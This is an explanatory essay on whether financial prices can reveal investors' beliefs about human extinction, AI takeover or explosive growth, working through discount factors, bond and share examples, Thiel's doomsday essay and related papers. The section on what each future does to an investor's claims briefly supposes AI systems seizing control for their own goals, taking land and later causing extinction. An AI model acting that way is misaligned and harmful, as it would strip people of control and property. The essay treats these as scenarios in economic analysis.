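# Why financial markets cannot price human extinction or AI takeover

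## How prices carry beliefs about the future

Financial markets set prices today for payments that may or may not arrive later. The price a buyer will pay depends partly on how likely the buyer thinks the payment is, so economists and central banks routinely use prices to infer investors' expectations about things such as inflation and interest rates. Some economists now want to use prices to learn whether investors expect artificial intelligence to transform the economy or end in catastrophe. But an investor who bets on the end of the world cannot collect the winnings, and people who have studied the question disagree about how much of the method still works in that case.

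Three possible futures are at issue. In extinction, everyone dies. In an AI takeover with survivors, which many writers call disempowerment, AI systems take control of the world from people, who go on living. In explosive growth, AI raises the growth of world output to about 30% a year or more, enough to double output in under three years.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses the 30% threshold and contrasts it with extinction as the other extreme. It also cites a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher who answered gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would result in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." That wording combines two outcomes that are quite different for an investor, since disempowerment leaves people alive who might still own something.

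People want a market forecast of these futures mostly because experts disagree so widely. Chow and colleagues report a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070. Those answers are several years old and AI has advanced quickly since, but experts still disagree. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes economists' views on growth as ranging from modest productivity gains to an explosion, and attributes the range to different assumptions, including how many tasks AI can take over and how quickly firms reorganise around it. Writing in The Japan Times in October 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi proposed looking instead at people with "skin in the game", since investors lose money when they are wrong and survey respondents do not.

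### Claims, states and the value of a dollar

A claim is any asset that promises future payment, such as a share, a bond, an option or a lease. A state is one way the future could turn out. *Elementary Asset Pricing Theory* (Border, 1984) starts from a list of states for tomorrow, exactly one of which will occur. A claim can pay a lot in some states and nothing in others.

Suppose that next year can go only two ways, and that investors put the chance of a good year at 90% and of a bad year at 10%. Two claims trade. A bond pays $100 whatever happens. A share pays $110 in a good year and $60 in a bad one. (All dollars here have constant purchasing power. William Sharpe's teaching text *Valuation* works through a similar economy, with an apple tree for the firm and the weather for the business cycle.)

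The share will not cost $5 more than the bond, even though it pays $105 on average, because a dollar is worth more to people in a bad year, when they have had to cut back, than in a good one. The economist John Cochrane (2008), in *Financial Markets and the Real Economy*, calls this "hunger" and measures it by how much happier you would be if you found a dollar on the street. The stochastic discount factor quantifies it as the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, divided by that state's probability.

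The simplest models calculate it from what people will be consuming:

stochastic discount factor = β × (consumption in that state ÷ consumption today)^(−γ)

Here β is a number slightly below 1 that stands for impatience, and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which in these models also sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Suppose β = 0.97 and γ = 2, and consumption rises by 4% in the good year and falls by 22% in the bad one. The stochastic discount factor is then about 0.90 in the good year and 1.60 in the bad year. It would be zero in a state with nobody left to consume.

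The price of any claim is the sum, over all states, of probability × payoff × stochastic discount factor. Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, writes this as p = E(mx), with m for the discount factor and x for the payoff, and treats most of the theory of asset pricing as variations on it. For the two claims:

- Bond: (0.9 × $100 × 0.90) + (0.1 × $100 × 1.60) = $81 + $16 = $97
- Share: (0.9 × $110 × 0.90) + (0.1 × $60 × 1.60) = $89.10 + $9.60 = $98.70

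The share pays $5 more than the bond on average but costs only $1.70 more, because it pays poorly in the year when its owner most needs the money.

### Why a price mixes belief with need

A third claim, crash insurance, pays $100 in a bad year and nothing in a good one. Its price is 0.1 × $100 × 1.60, or $16. The investors in this example believe a bad year has a 10% chance, but dividing the $16 by the $97 that a certain $100 costs, to estimate that chance from prices, gives 16.5%. The estimate is too high because investors pay extra for money that arrives in a bad year, when they will want it more. Similarly, Cochrane points out that people are happy to hold fire insurance even though they expect to lose money on it, because it pays out when their house has burned down.

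Economists call the 16.5% a risk-neutral probability, meaning the probability that would explain the price if people valued a dollar equally in every state. Real markets routinely produce such probabilities, including Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Each contract is thus a claim on the states in which its event happens. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, give an example from July 2025. A contract that would pay if the Federal Reserve's interest rate ended the year above 4% traded at 40 cents, and one for a rate above 4.25% traded at 22 cents. From the 18-cent difference, they infer an 18% chance of a rate between the two. They add that this probability is risk-neutral, so risk premiums may make it differ from what traders believe.

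The mixture is hard to separate. Each row of this table gives exactly the same prices: $97 for the bond, $98.70 for the share and $16 for the crash insurance.

| Chance investors give a bad year | Discount factor, bad year | Discount factor, good year | Average return on the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 1.60 | 0.90 | 6.4% |
| 5% | 3.20 | 0.85 | 8.9% |

Investors in the top row see a real chance of a crash but would hardly mind being poor, while those in the bottom row think a crash is unlikely but dread it. Both groups would produce the same prices, so nobody could use prices to tell them apart. Cochrane illustrates this with two planets, Earth, where consumption is volatile, and Mars, where it is perfectly smooth. Prices that make sense on one would be irrational on the other, and you can't work out from price data alone which planet you are on.

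In principle, someone could work out which row is right by watching returns for long enough and comparing them with the last column. But bad years come only once every ten or twenty years, so this would take many decades.

This mixture is useful for some purposes. In *Optimal Outlooks*, a 2012 talk, Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, argued that policymakers should base decisions on risk-neutral probabilities. His example was a supervisor deciding whether large banks may pay dividends. A loss in a deep recession hurts more than the same loss in a boom, and market prices already reflect this difference. But anyone who wants to know only how likely an event is has to remove that weighting. In *Optimal policy and market-based expectations*, Bauer and Rudebusch (2015) advise caution even in using market prices for ordinary forecasts of inflation and interest rates,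 because premiums for risk and for how easily an asset trades also move prices.

### The safe bond and the real interest rate

A safe bond pays the same amount in every state, so its price depends only on the average discount factor, which is 0.97 in the example. When the bond's price moves, it is because investors have changed how they value future money. A share price can also move because investors have changed their minds about the company's future payments, and the price does not separate the two causes. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, study government bonds for this reason.

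The real interest rate, r, is the interest rate after inflation. It measures how much extra a saver can consume later by giving up some consumption now. In the example, a $97 bond pays $100 a year later, so r is about 3.1%. Cochrane explains that r is higher when people are impatient. It is also higher when they expect to be much richer later, because an extra dollar will mean less to them then. Uncertainty lowers r, because people who fear a bad year save for it even at a lower rate. This effect can be large. If investors in the example became certain of the good year, the average discount factor would drop to 0.90, the bond would fall to $90, and r would rise to about 11%. Economists write the exact relation as the Euler equation, the condition that a saver gains nothing by moving a little consumption between now and later.

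Most bonds promise a fixed number of dollars, so their yields include expected inflation. Inflation-linked bonds, which the United States Treasury sells as TIPS, raise their payments in step with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates that anyone can look up. Chow and colleagues explain that earlier researchers mostly had to estimate expected inflation and subtract it because linked bonds are fairly new. The paper's American data begin in 1999 and its British data in 1985. No actual bond fully meets the definition of safe. A Treasury bond comes close, but only in states of the world where the Treasury still exists and pays.

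### The equity premium

The equity premium is the average return on shares minus the average return on safe bonds. In the example it is 6.4% less 3.1%, or 3.3 percentage points. Investors earn it for holding shares, which do badly in bad years.

The actual premium has been far larger, and economists have struggled to explain it. Cochrane reports that over the fifty years before he wrote, US shares earned an average real return of 9%, against about 1% on Treasury bills. Share returns had a standard deviation of about 16%, so investors earned about half a point of premium for each point of risk. In the standard model, that ratio can be no larger than about γ times the standard deviation of consumption growth, which was only about 1%, so γ would have to be at least about 50. With a γ of 50, a person whose spending fell by 1% would value an extra dollar about 65% more than before, which is true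 of hardly anyone. With a γ of 2, the increase would be about 2%. Cochrane concludes that either people are far more averse to risk than economists had thought, the returns were largely luck, or something is deeply wrong with the model.

The puzzle matters to anyone who wants to infer probabilities from prices, because separating belief from need requires an independent measure of need. The obvious measure, calculated by applying the standard formula to consumption data, fails badly to explain the best-known facts about the stock market.

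### How traders correct a wrong price

Economists take prices seriously because people can profit by trading against a wrong price. Their trades push the price toward the correct one.

Traders can correct some prices without having an opinion about the future. Suppose a dealer will pay $20 for the crash insurance. A trader can sell it to him and build the same claim by buying 2.2 bonds and selling two borrowed shares. The bonds cost $213.40 and the shares sell for $197.40, so the claim costs $16 to build. In a good year the bonds pay $220 and the trader owes $220 on the shares. In a bad year the bonds pay $220, the trader owes $120 on the shares, and the remaining $100 goes to the dealer. The trader keeps $4 either way, and will repeat the trade until the dealer lowers his price. Sharpe notes that such opportunities are "few and fleeting" in real markets.

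This sort of trading, which economists call arbitrage, only keeps prices consistent with each other. If everyone has underestimated the chance of a bad year, all three prices can be consistent and still be wrong. Correcting them takes someone who knows better and is willing to bet on it. An investor who has worked out that bad years come three times in ten will think the crash insurance is very cheap at $16 and buy it. Her buying pushes the price up, and as Cochrane describes it, this continues until the people trading no longer think the price is too low. If the price stayed at $16, buying the insurance every year for ten years would cost her $160 and bring in about $300. She would then have more money to bet with and the people who sold to her would have less, so her opinion would have more influence on the next price. She may not have to wait for a crash, since she can sell at a profit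 once others agree with her, but whoever buys from her will pay the higher price only if they expect the claim to pay out eventually.

The efficient market hypothesis holds that this process works well enough for prices to reflect what people know. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) appealed to it in the online post that preceded their paper, where they first proposed using interest rates to judge how soon investors expect transformative AI. Market prices have a good record of predicting ordinary events. Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi prices 150 days before a Federal Reserve meeting were about as accurate as the professional forecasters surveyed by the New York Fed, and that the most likely outcome implied by prices the day before a meeting had occurred every time. But these meetings happen every few weeks and their outcomes are beyond dispute, so traders who are wrong soon find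 out and lose money.

The correction depends on the claim paying when the event happens and on the winner being able to use the money. Cochrane's pricing equation assumes both, since the investor gives up some consumption today, receives the payoff tomorrow, and is there to consume it. Life insurance comes closest to an exception. Sharpe lists it among the few claims that pay in only one state, the one in which the insured person is dead, so the buyer can't spend the payout. People buy it because their spouse or children can use the money after they die.

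## The argument that nobody collects on a bet on extinction

Art Cashin, a veteran trader on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, liked to tell a story about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. In the version he wrote down, which appears in *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea*, a rumour that Russia had launched its rockets reached Wall Street near the end of the day, and the Dow fell sharply. Cashin, then 18, tried to sell and failed. He ran to a nearby bar and told an older trader known as Professor Jack, who said that when you hear the missiles are flying, you buy, because if you're wrong "the trade will never clear. We'll all be dead." In another version, quoted by Today in the Markets, Cashin was 19 or 20 and wanted to bet $100 on a fall by buying a put, an option that gains value when prices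 drop, but the story ends the same way.

Buyers pay for shares, and sellers deliver them, some days after they agree on a price. Suppose a rumour that missiles are in the air pushes the price of a share from its usual $100 down to $90. If the rumour is false, a buyer pays $90 for a share that will soon be worth $100 again, and if it is true, he dies before he has to pay. Buying is better than selling however likely he thinks the rumour is to be true, so the price he will pay doesn't show how likely he thinks it is.

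The delay matters because Jack gives up nothing until he knows whether he has survived. If he had to pay the $90 immediately, he couldn't spend it that evening, so he would care about the odds. His indifference to the odds also depends on the war killing everyone. If he and the exchange both survived, he would owe $90 for a share in a ruined economy.

Jack's reasoning answers a common way of reading markets. City AM's *The S&P500 says the Cuban missile crisis never happened* reports the view of Lars Christensen, chief analyst at Danske Bank, that the crisis can't have been so dangerous, since American share prices stayed flat for 13 days and would have dropped "like a stone" if war had been close. But cash is also a claim on the future, and dead people can't use it. Selling shares would have helped only those who spent the proceeds before the missiles landed, and few people can spend much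 more than usual in 13 days.

### Thiel's essay

The investor Peter Thiel built a theory of markets on the same idea in *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, an essay in the journal *Policy Review* (Hoover Institution, 2008). He starts from the claim that technology has made the end of the world a practical possibility. His main example is nuclear weapons. Five declared nuclear powers kept an uneasy balance during the Cold War, but he believes that no balance can hold beyond some number of powers. Yet share prices keep climbing, and the news and business pages seem to describe different worlds.

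Thiel's explanation is that investors gain nothing by thinking about it. Someone who prepares for the apocalypse misses good investments if it never comes, and has nothing to buy if it does. "Heads or tails, they lose," he writes. The manager of a mutual fund has no reason to worry about thermonuclear war, since it would leave no funds and no managers. (Thiel counts any future in which capitalism fails as an apocalypse, but his argument is clearest for doom in the strict sense, where everyone dies.)

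He wants investors to keep the danger in mind, ask what the world must look like if catastrophe never happens, and buy whatever will do well there. Suppose, he writes, that a company's shares will each be worth $100 if globalisation succeeds, that the chance of success is 1 in 10, and that the alternative is "too terrible to consider". In theory a share should cost $10, but it will be worth $100 in every world where investors survive. He asks whether it would make sense to pay more than $10, "and indeed any price up to $100", and suggests that people who see no alternative may do so. A bubble could then be a sign that investors are afraid. He argues that people risked so much on internet shares in 1999 because they had stopped believing in a future anywhere else.

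Other investors took the idea seriously. In *Apocalypse and Bubbles*, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson summarised the essay and said he couldn't tell whether he believed it, but that it would now be part of how he thought about valuations.

### What the share is worth

Suppose, for simplicity, that survivors will value an extra dollar as much as people do today. The stochastic discount factor is then 1 if civilisation succeeds and 0 if everyone dies. Thiel's share costs 0.1 × $100 × 1, or $10, and any payment due after extinction would add nothing to that price.

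A safe bond that promises $1 on the same date has the same weakness, since it also pays only if people survive. It costs 0.1 × $1 × 1, or 10 cents, so the share costs as much as 100 bonds. Here are the same two claims at other odds:

| Chance of survival | Share, in today's dollars | Bond, in today's dollars | Share, in bonds | Interest rate on the bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90 | $0.90 | 100 | 11% |
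| 50% | $50 | $0.50 | 100 | 100% |
| 10% | $10 | $0.10 | 100 | 900% |
| 1% | $1 | $0.01 | 100 | 9,900% |

The risk of extinction lowers the prices of the share and the bond by the same proportion, so it changes the price of each relative to a dollar spent today but not relative to the other.

At Thiel's odds, paying $50 for the share makes sense only if bonds also cost 50 cents, and even then only for someone who can't spend the money today. If bonds cost 10 cents, $50 would buy 500 of them, which would pay survivors $500, compared with $100 from the share. Spending the $50 now is also better than a 1 in 10 chance of $100. Thiel's fund manager can't spend the money, because his clients have already decided how much to invest and he can only move it between assets. He is therefore right to ignore doom. His clients can spend their money instead of investing it, so the odds matter to them.

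The $100 figure is also a correct price, but for a forward contract, in which two people fix a price today and exchange the money and the asset on a later date. If that date falls after the danger has passed, the buyer pays only if she is alive, and in that case the share is worth $100, so she can safely agree to any price up to $100. Professor Jack's purchase was in effect a forward contract lasting a few days.

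Thiel's $10 is, if anything, too high, because he expects success to bring prosperity that "can scarcely be imagined", and richer people value an extra dollar less. If survivors consumed twice as much as people do now and γ were 2, the discount factor would be 0.25 before accounting for impatience. The share would then cost $2.50 and the bond 2.5 cents, so the share would still cost as much as 100 bonds.

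### Prices as forecasts conditional on survival

Andrews and Farboodi show that doom cancels in this way between any two claims that pay on the same date. Write M for the stochastic discount factor on that date, Y and Y′ for the two payoffs, and q for the probability that M is above zero. The vertical bar means "given that":

price of Y = E[MY] = q × E[MY | M > 0] + (1 − q) × 0

price of Y ÷ price of Y′ = E[MY | M > 0] ÷ E[MY′ | M > 0]

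The first line separates the states in which a dollar is worth something to somebody from those in which it isn't. In the second line, q multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

Textbooks usually rule out an M of zero. If M were zero in some state, a claim that paid only in that state would be free, and a free claim that sometimes pays looks like an arbitrage. Andrews and Farboodi require only that M is never negative, because a payout after extinction is worth nothing to anyone. They point out that M could also be zero in a post-scarcity economy, where everyone can already consume as much as they like and an extra dollar adds nothing. The ratio of two prices therefore leaves out that kind of utopia as well as extinction.

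On this argument, markets can still produce a survival-conditional price, which is a forecast that applies only if people are still around to use the money. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a Democrat wins the 2040 presidential election costs 30 cents, and a bond that pays $1 on the same day costs 60 cents. The ratio, 50%, is the risk-neutral probability that a Democrat wins, given that humanity lasts until 2040. A trader who puts the chance of extinction by then at 1% and another who puts it at 40% could agree on that 50% without noticing their disagreement about extinction.

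Bond traders routinely make forecasts of this kind when they estimate inflation. Suppose a 20-year ordinary Treasury bond yields 4.5% and an inflation-linked one yields 2%. Per dollar promised, the ordinary bond costs about 62% as much as the linked one, which implies inflation of about 2.5% a year. If investors came to fear a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and nothing else changed, both yields would rise by about a percentage point. The ratio of the two prices would stay at 62%, and the inflation forecast would stay at 2.5%. Andrews and Farboodi use this ratio as a test. If it moves when AI news arrives, a change in the probability that M is zero can't be the whole explanation. If it doesn't move, investors may have become much more afraid of extinction, or their fear may not have changed.

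This result holds only if both claims pay on the same date. A 1% yearly chance of extinction lowers the price of a dollar due in 50 years, relative to a dollar due next year, by about 39%. A share pays dividends over many years, so comparing its price with that of a one-year bond does not entirely remove the effect of extinction risk.

Beliefs about the surviving states also have to stay the same, which partly supports Thiel's account of the internet bubble. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that internet companies triumph, a 10% chance that older industries carry on and internet shares pay nothing, and an 80% chance of doom. An internet share that pays $100 if the companies triumph costs $10, and a bond that pays $1 in either surviving state costs 20 cents, so the share costs 50 bonds. Investors then lose all hope for the older industries and raise the chance of doom to 90%. The share still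 costs $10, but the bond falls to 10 cents, so the share costs 100 bonds. Greater fear of doom has doubled the share's price relative to bonds, although investors are no more hopeful about the internet.

However, the price in today's dollars hasn't moved, so in this model greater fear of doom can't explain why internet shares rose in dollars in the late 1990s. Thiel also suggests that extreme valuations may measure how narrow humanity's path to a good future is. But if investors thought that the internet's failure would kill everyone, they would pay 100 bonds whether they thought success was 90% likely or 10% likely. In dollars they would pay $90 in the first case and $10 in the second, so if valuations measured anything about the path, high ones would suggest that investors thought it was wide.

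### Three claims that people run together

The slogan that nobody collects on a bet on extinction can mean at least three things. The first is that nobody gains by holding a claim that pays only if humanity goes extinct. The second is that the risk of extinction does not affect the relative prices of claims that pay on the same date. The third is that the risk does not affect any price. Thiel needs roughly this third meaning to explain the stock market's steady climb by the futility of doomsday bets.

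Nobody should pay for a ticket that promises $1 million on extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Its price is probability × $1 million × 0, which is zero whether the chance is one in a million or nine in ten. The two lines of algebra above show that the chance of extinction also cancels out of relative prices. It can still affect dollar prices, as the table of share and bond prices shows. When the chance of survival falls from 90% to 10%, the share falls from $90 to $10, although the ticket still costs nothing and the share still costs 100 bonds.

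The risk of extinction can affect prices even if nobody can collect on a bet on it. People who expect to die have less reason to save, so they offer less for any asset that pays out later. Someone convinced that the end is coming can save less, or borrow, and enjoy the money beforehand even if nobody else ever agrees. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make this argument in their online post, summarizing it as "You can short the apocalypse" in a reply that names Thiel.

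The prospect of extinction might still have almost no effect on actual prices. People who expect to die might not change how much they save, or those who do might own too little to move prices. Both claims need evidence about how people behave, because the fact that a dead investor can't collect doesn't settle either one.

Thiel also describes the opposite of a doomsday bet, selling insurance against global catastrophe. He argues that in any world where investors survive, the insurer is likely to keep much of the premium, even if it misjudged the risk. He finds it striking that Warren Buffett moved Berkshire Hathaway towards insurance and reinsurance (insurance for insurers). In a footnote, he explains that the insurer keeps the whole premium in a quiet year. A disaster like the September 11 attacks costs it money, but it can charge more afterwards, and insurance shares rallied in 2001. After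 a surprise nuclear bomb, he expects a government to bail the insurer out or cancel some of the policies. If the catastrophe destroys markets and governments, there may be nobody left to make a claim.

An insurer can profit from promising to pay out on extinction only if its customers misunderstand what they are buying. Suppose a policy promises $100 after a great earthquake, which has a 5% chance, and another $100 on extinction, which has a 10% chance. Leaving aside any premium for risk, the policy is worth $5 to a customer who realizes she can't collect on extinction. If competition holds the price to $5, the insurer makes nothing from the extinction promise. It gains $10 only if a customer pays $15 because she values both promises.

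### Why the correction has to come first

The buyer of crash insurance could sell it at a profit once others agreed with her. A bet on extinction can't pay, but perhaps a bet that others will start to fear extinction could. Chow and colleagues recommend this kind of bet to readers who think markets underestimate how soon AI will transform the world or destroy it. Such a reader can borrow government bonds, sell them, and buy them back for less once interest rates have risen. Chow and colleagues concede that the plan fails if AI kills everyone overnight, because investors would have no time to recognize the danger.

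Suppose a bond pays $1 next year. One trader thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction before then, which would make the bond worth 50 cents. Everyone else is certain of survival, so it costs $1 (again ignoring impatience). She borrows a bond and sells it for $1. Her broker keeps the $1 as security, so she can't spend it, and charges her 5 cents in fees.

If other investors come to share her fear in time, she buys the bond back for 50 cents and has 45 cents to spend. If they don't, she loses 5 cents if the world survives, and her account is irrelevant if it ends. So if the bond's price has no chance of correcting before the event, she loses money in every outcome where money is useful to her, even if she has the odds exactly right. But on these numbers, the trade is worthwhile on average if the chance of a timely correction is above about 5%.

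The extinction ticket offers no such opportunity. Its correct price is zero, so a trader can resell it at a profit only to someone who misjudges its value or hopes to find a buyer who does. Selling the borrowed bond is different because the correct price of a bond falls when people expect doom.

Chow and colleagues argue that anyone who refuses the bet because the price may not correct in time must believe both that catastrophe would arrive very suddenly and that the forces that normally push markets towards the right price are weak. But the suddenness itself weakens those forces. If each trader thinks the others won't be convinced before the end, each stays out, and the price doesn't move. Several months of smaller disasters might move it, because they would give the worried traders evidence to show others and time to take their profits.

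A trader who is right can also lose money through bad timing. Chow and colleagues warn that interest rates may move against her first, and that she may be unable to keep her position open until they turn.

As long as the world lasts, wealth gradually shifts towards people who ignore the risk of extinction. Imagine two investors who start with $100 each and hold the same assets. One expects to survive and spends 3% of his wealth each year. The other sees a 2% yearly chance of extinction, so she puts less weight on the future and spends 5%. After 30 years she has a little over half as much as he does, even if 2% was the right number. She enjoyed the extra spending, so she hasn't made a mistake, but she now has less influence on prices than he does. Thiel similarly writes that people who predict financial doomsday have been wrong for so long that they have no significant capital left to invest.

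## What extinction, AI takeover and explosive growth each do to an investor's claims

Professor Jack assumed that the missiles would kill everyone. In less simple futures, the value of a claim depends on whether the investor is alive, whether anyone pays what the claim promises, and how much an extra dollar is worth to her by then. In the pricing formula, the payoff reflects whether anyone pays, and the stochastic discount factor reflects whether she is alive and how much she needs the money. The formula multiplies the two, so if either is zero in some future, that future adds nothing to the claim's price.

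| Future | Is the owner alive? | Does anyone pay? | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | No | No | Zero |
| Slow extinction, after years of warning | For a while | Perhaps, until near the end | Positive at first, then zero |
| AI takeover that strips people of their property | Yes | No | High |
| State seizure of AI companies | Yes | Not on AI shares, probably on others | Depends on who gets the gains |
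| Collapse of the financial system | Yes | Often not | High |
| Explosive growth with property intact | Yes | Yes | Low for the newly rich, perhaps high for others |
| Complete abundance | Yes | Perhaps | Zero |

An AI takeover could belong in several of these rows. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives two reasons to expect one. Companies may hand their decisions to AI because it is cheaper and their competitors are doing the same, or AI systems may seize control to pursue their own goals. The paper's takeover scenarios range from the most hopeful, "cornucopia", in which the AI's goals match human flourishing, to the worst, which ends in extinction. So an investor who knew that AI would take over still wouldn't know which claims to hold. If companies handed over control to save money, dividends might continue for years, because letting software run a firm doesn't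 require cancelling its shares.

The effect of slow extinction on a claim depends on when the claim pays. Suppose everyone learns that humanity has five years left. A bond due in ten years becomes worthless immediately. One due in three years keeps some value, although borrowers with five years to live have little reason to protect their credit. A share that pays $4 a year can return only about $20 more, whatever it cost before. Money may also buy less. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that enjoyable goods could jump in price as people try to use up their wealth before they die or lose power. But investors may not get a warning, even if extinction is delayed. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI already in control might cause extinction years later, once it learned something new or gained a new ability.

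If growth is explosive and property stays intact, people survive and their claims pay out, but an extra dollar becomes less valuable only to those who get richer. Growiec and Prettner argue that once machines can do all the essential work, people will keep their jobs only while they cost less than the machines, and eventually they will cost more. Someone who lives on wages could then get poorer even as world output soars.

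This could even reverse the usual prediction that faster growth raises interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces an abstract describing a model in which households differ from one another. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, well short of explosive, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the equity premium widens from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that such a result can happen when the gains from AI go to households that own risky assets, while the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Those households then want safe dollars more than before, even though the average person is getting richer.

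### Thiel's "secular apocalypse"

In his essay for the Hoover Institution's journal, Thiel groups most bad futures together as a "secular apocalypse", which he defines as "a world where capitalism fails". The term covers humanity's self-destruction, but also wars and crises that push rich countries into fascism or anarchy. If the world ends, he writes, even gold coins locked away in the remotest corner of the planet will be worthless. He is almost as pessimistic about the futures that people survive, and says there are "no good investments" in a century where globalisation fails.

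He is right that gold would be worthless after extinction. After a collapse into anarchy, though, survivors would still need food, shelter and something to trade, and a person with a farm she can defend would be much better off than one with an index fund. A fascist dictatorship may leave shareholders in its favourite companies alone.

These differences affect prices. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a collapse next year cancels every share and cuts consumption by about 65%. With a γ of 2, the discount factor is about 8 in a collapse and 0.95 otherwise. A share and a plot of farmland each yield $100 in normal times. After a collapse, the share yields nothing, but landowners have a 30% chance of keeping their land, which would still yield $100.

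- Share: 0.95 × $100 × 0.95 = $90.25
- Land: $90.25 + (0.05 × 0.3 × $100 × 8) = $102.25

If investors raise the chance of collapse to 10%, the share falls to $85.50 and the land rises to $109.50. If they fear extinction instead, the land and the share cost the same, $90.25 at a 5% chance and $85.50 at 10%. A widening gap between land and share prices could therefore indicate a growing fear of dispossession, but not of extinction.

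It would be hard to infer the probability of collapse from that gap. The gap between land and shares would be the same $12 if the collapse were twice as likely and landowners were half as likely to keep their land. Land prices also rise for reasons unrelated to collapse, such as demand for housing.

An AI takeover might leave people with less than anarchy would. Growiec and Prettner think people and AI could come into conflict over energy and raw materials, and land provides both. If AI systems took the farms too, land would pay its owners nothing, just like shares. Thiel is right to equate dispossession with extinction only if survivors can't keep anything they bought beforehand. If they can keep a field, a sack of rice or a gold coin, people have a reason to buy it now, and its price will depend partly on how likely that future seems.

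### Why extinction and abundance look alike

An extra dollar is worth nothing in complete abundance, just as it is after extinction, so equal chances of either have the same effect on a bond's price. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction within a year, and the discount factor is 0.97 otherwise. A bond that promises $1 costs 0.9 × 0.97, or about 87 cents, which means an interest rate of about 14.5%. The bond would cost the same if there were a 10% chance of abundance instead, or a 5% chance of each, so an investor can't tell from the interest rate alone which outcome the market expects.

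Andrews and Farboodi accept this limit in their own model. It has a single uncertain date after which asset prices no longer matter to anyone's welfare, and that date can mark either an existential disaster or the arrival of a post-scarcity society. The model can therefore convert bond yields into a probability of some extreme outcome, but not into separate probabilities for the two.

Very fast growth would affect an investor's claims in nearly the same way as abundance, even if people never run out of wants. Growiec and Prettner think full automation could raise growth to 20–30% a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware. After 20 years at 25%, people would consume about 87 times as much as today. With a γ of 2, an extra dollar would then be worth about 1/7,500 of what it is worth now, so a bond that paid only in that future would be nearly worthless.

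Comparing share and bond prices can help separate expectations of explosive growth from expectations of extinction, because dividends may grow along with the economy. If a dividend also grew 87-fold, the share would be worth 87 times as much in that future, relative to the bond, as it would be without the growth. After extinction, both would be worth nothing. A rise in share prices relative to bonds that pay on the same dates could therefore be a sign that investors expect explosive growth. The comparison doesn't help identify expectations of complete abundance, because even an enormous dividend would then be worth nothing.

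### Who would have to pay after a disaster

Investors can buy several kinds of claim that pay when things go wrong. Each one needs somebody to pay.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value in a crash. On an exchange, a clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller and collects collateral from the seller in advance. This works well in an ordinary crash, but after a takeover or a financial collapse the option would pay only if the clearing house were still operating and the collateral, usually cash and government bonds, were still worth something.

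The buyer of a credit default swap pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates her if a borrower defaults. *Credit Default Swaps Do Not Insure U.S. Debt* (2011), from the American think tank CEPR, compares a swap on US government debt to a New York insurer's policy against a nuclear bomb on New York, since the bomb would almost certainly destroy the insurer too. CEPR doubts that any seller would still be around if the government truly failed to pay. Sellers would survive if payment were only a few days late, so swap prices probably reflect arguments over the federal debt limit more than the risk that the United States will fall.

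Traders seem to understand this. Euromoney put the potential gain on a US default swap at 45 points, or $45 for every $100 insured, yet the net amount of protection outstanding was below $6 billion. It mentions, among other problems, that the bank selling the protection might be unable to pay. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the most actively traded of these swaps during the 2023 debt-limit standoff paid in euros, a sensible choice for anyone who thinks a default would damage the dollar.

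An unreliable seller lowers the price of a default swap. Suppose a true default has a 2% chance, an extra dollar would then be worth three times as much as today, and the seller would be able to pay one time in five. A swap that promises $100 is worth 0.02 × 0.2 × $100 × 3, or $1.20. With a perfectly reliable seller it would be worth $6. Someone who took the $6 price for a probability would get 6%, which is too high because investors value money more in a disaster. The $1.20 price would give them 1.2%, which is too low because the seller probably won't be able to pay.

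Catastrophe bonds avoid part of this problem because investors put their money into a trust at the start, and an insurance company takes it if a named disaster occurs. But the trust usually holds government securities or something similar, so it depends on the government's survival. Most of these bonds cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and ordinary property insurance commonly excludes war and nuclear accidents. If a policy does cover a very large disaster, the insurer's other customers will probably be claiming at the same time.

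The closest thing to a market in the end of capitalism appeared before the 2008 financial crisis. In *End-of-the-World Trade*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes insurance that would pay only if about a third of Europe's leading investment-grade companies, or half of North America's, defaulted on their debts. When he asked a banker what could trigger the North American payout, the banker could think only of "a revolutionary Marxist government in Washington". Insurance on $10 million normally cost $2,000 to $3,000 a year. By early November 2007 it cost $20,000 to $30,000, and the banker said it was hard to buy much from a trustworthy seller.

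If those prices were probabilities, the yearly chance of capitalism collapsing had risen from about 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 400. But MacKenzie explains that buyers didn't expect a payout after a collapse, because they had no reason to think the sellers would survive it. They bought the insurance because its price moved with the rest of the credit market, which offset their other risks. Traders also had to show that they had offset those risks before they could record profits on their deals. The insurance was worth buying even from bond insurers who would almost certainly be bankrupt long before any payout.

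Some of the price rise had little to do with the risk of collapse. Investors who had sold this insurance with borrowed money had to buy it back when their losses reached set limits, and MacKenzie reports that even the fear of reaching those limits disturbed the market. So a claim can trade actively even if nobody expects it to pay out in the disaster it covers, as long as it is useful beforehand, and its price then depends mostly on that usefulness.

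### AI shares as a hedge against losing out to AI

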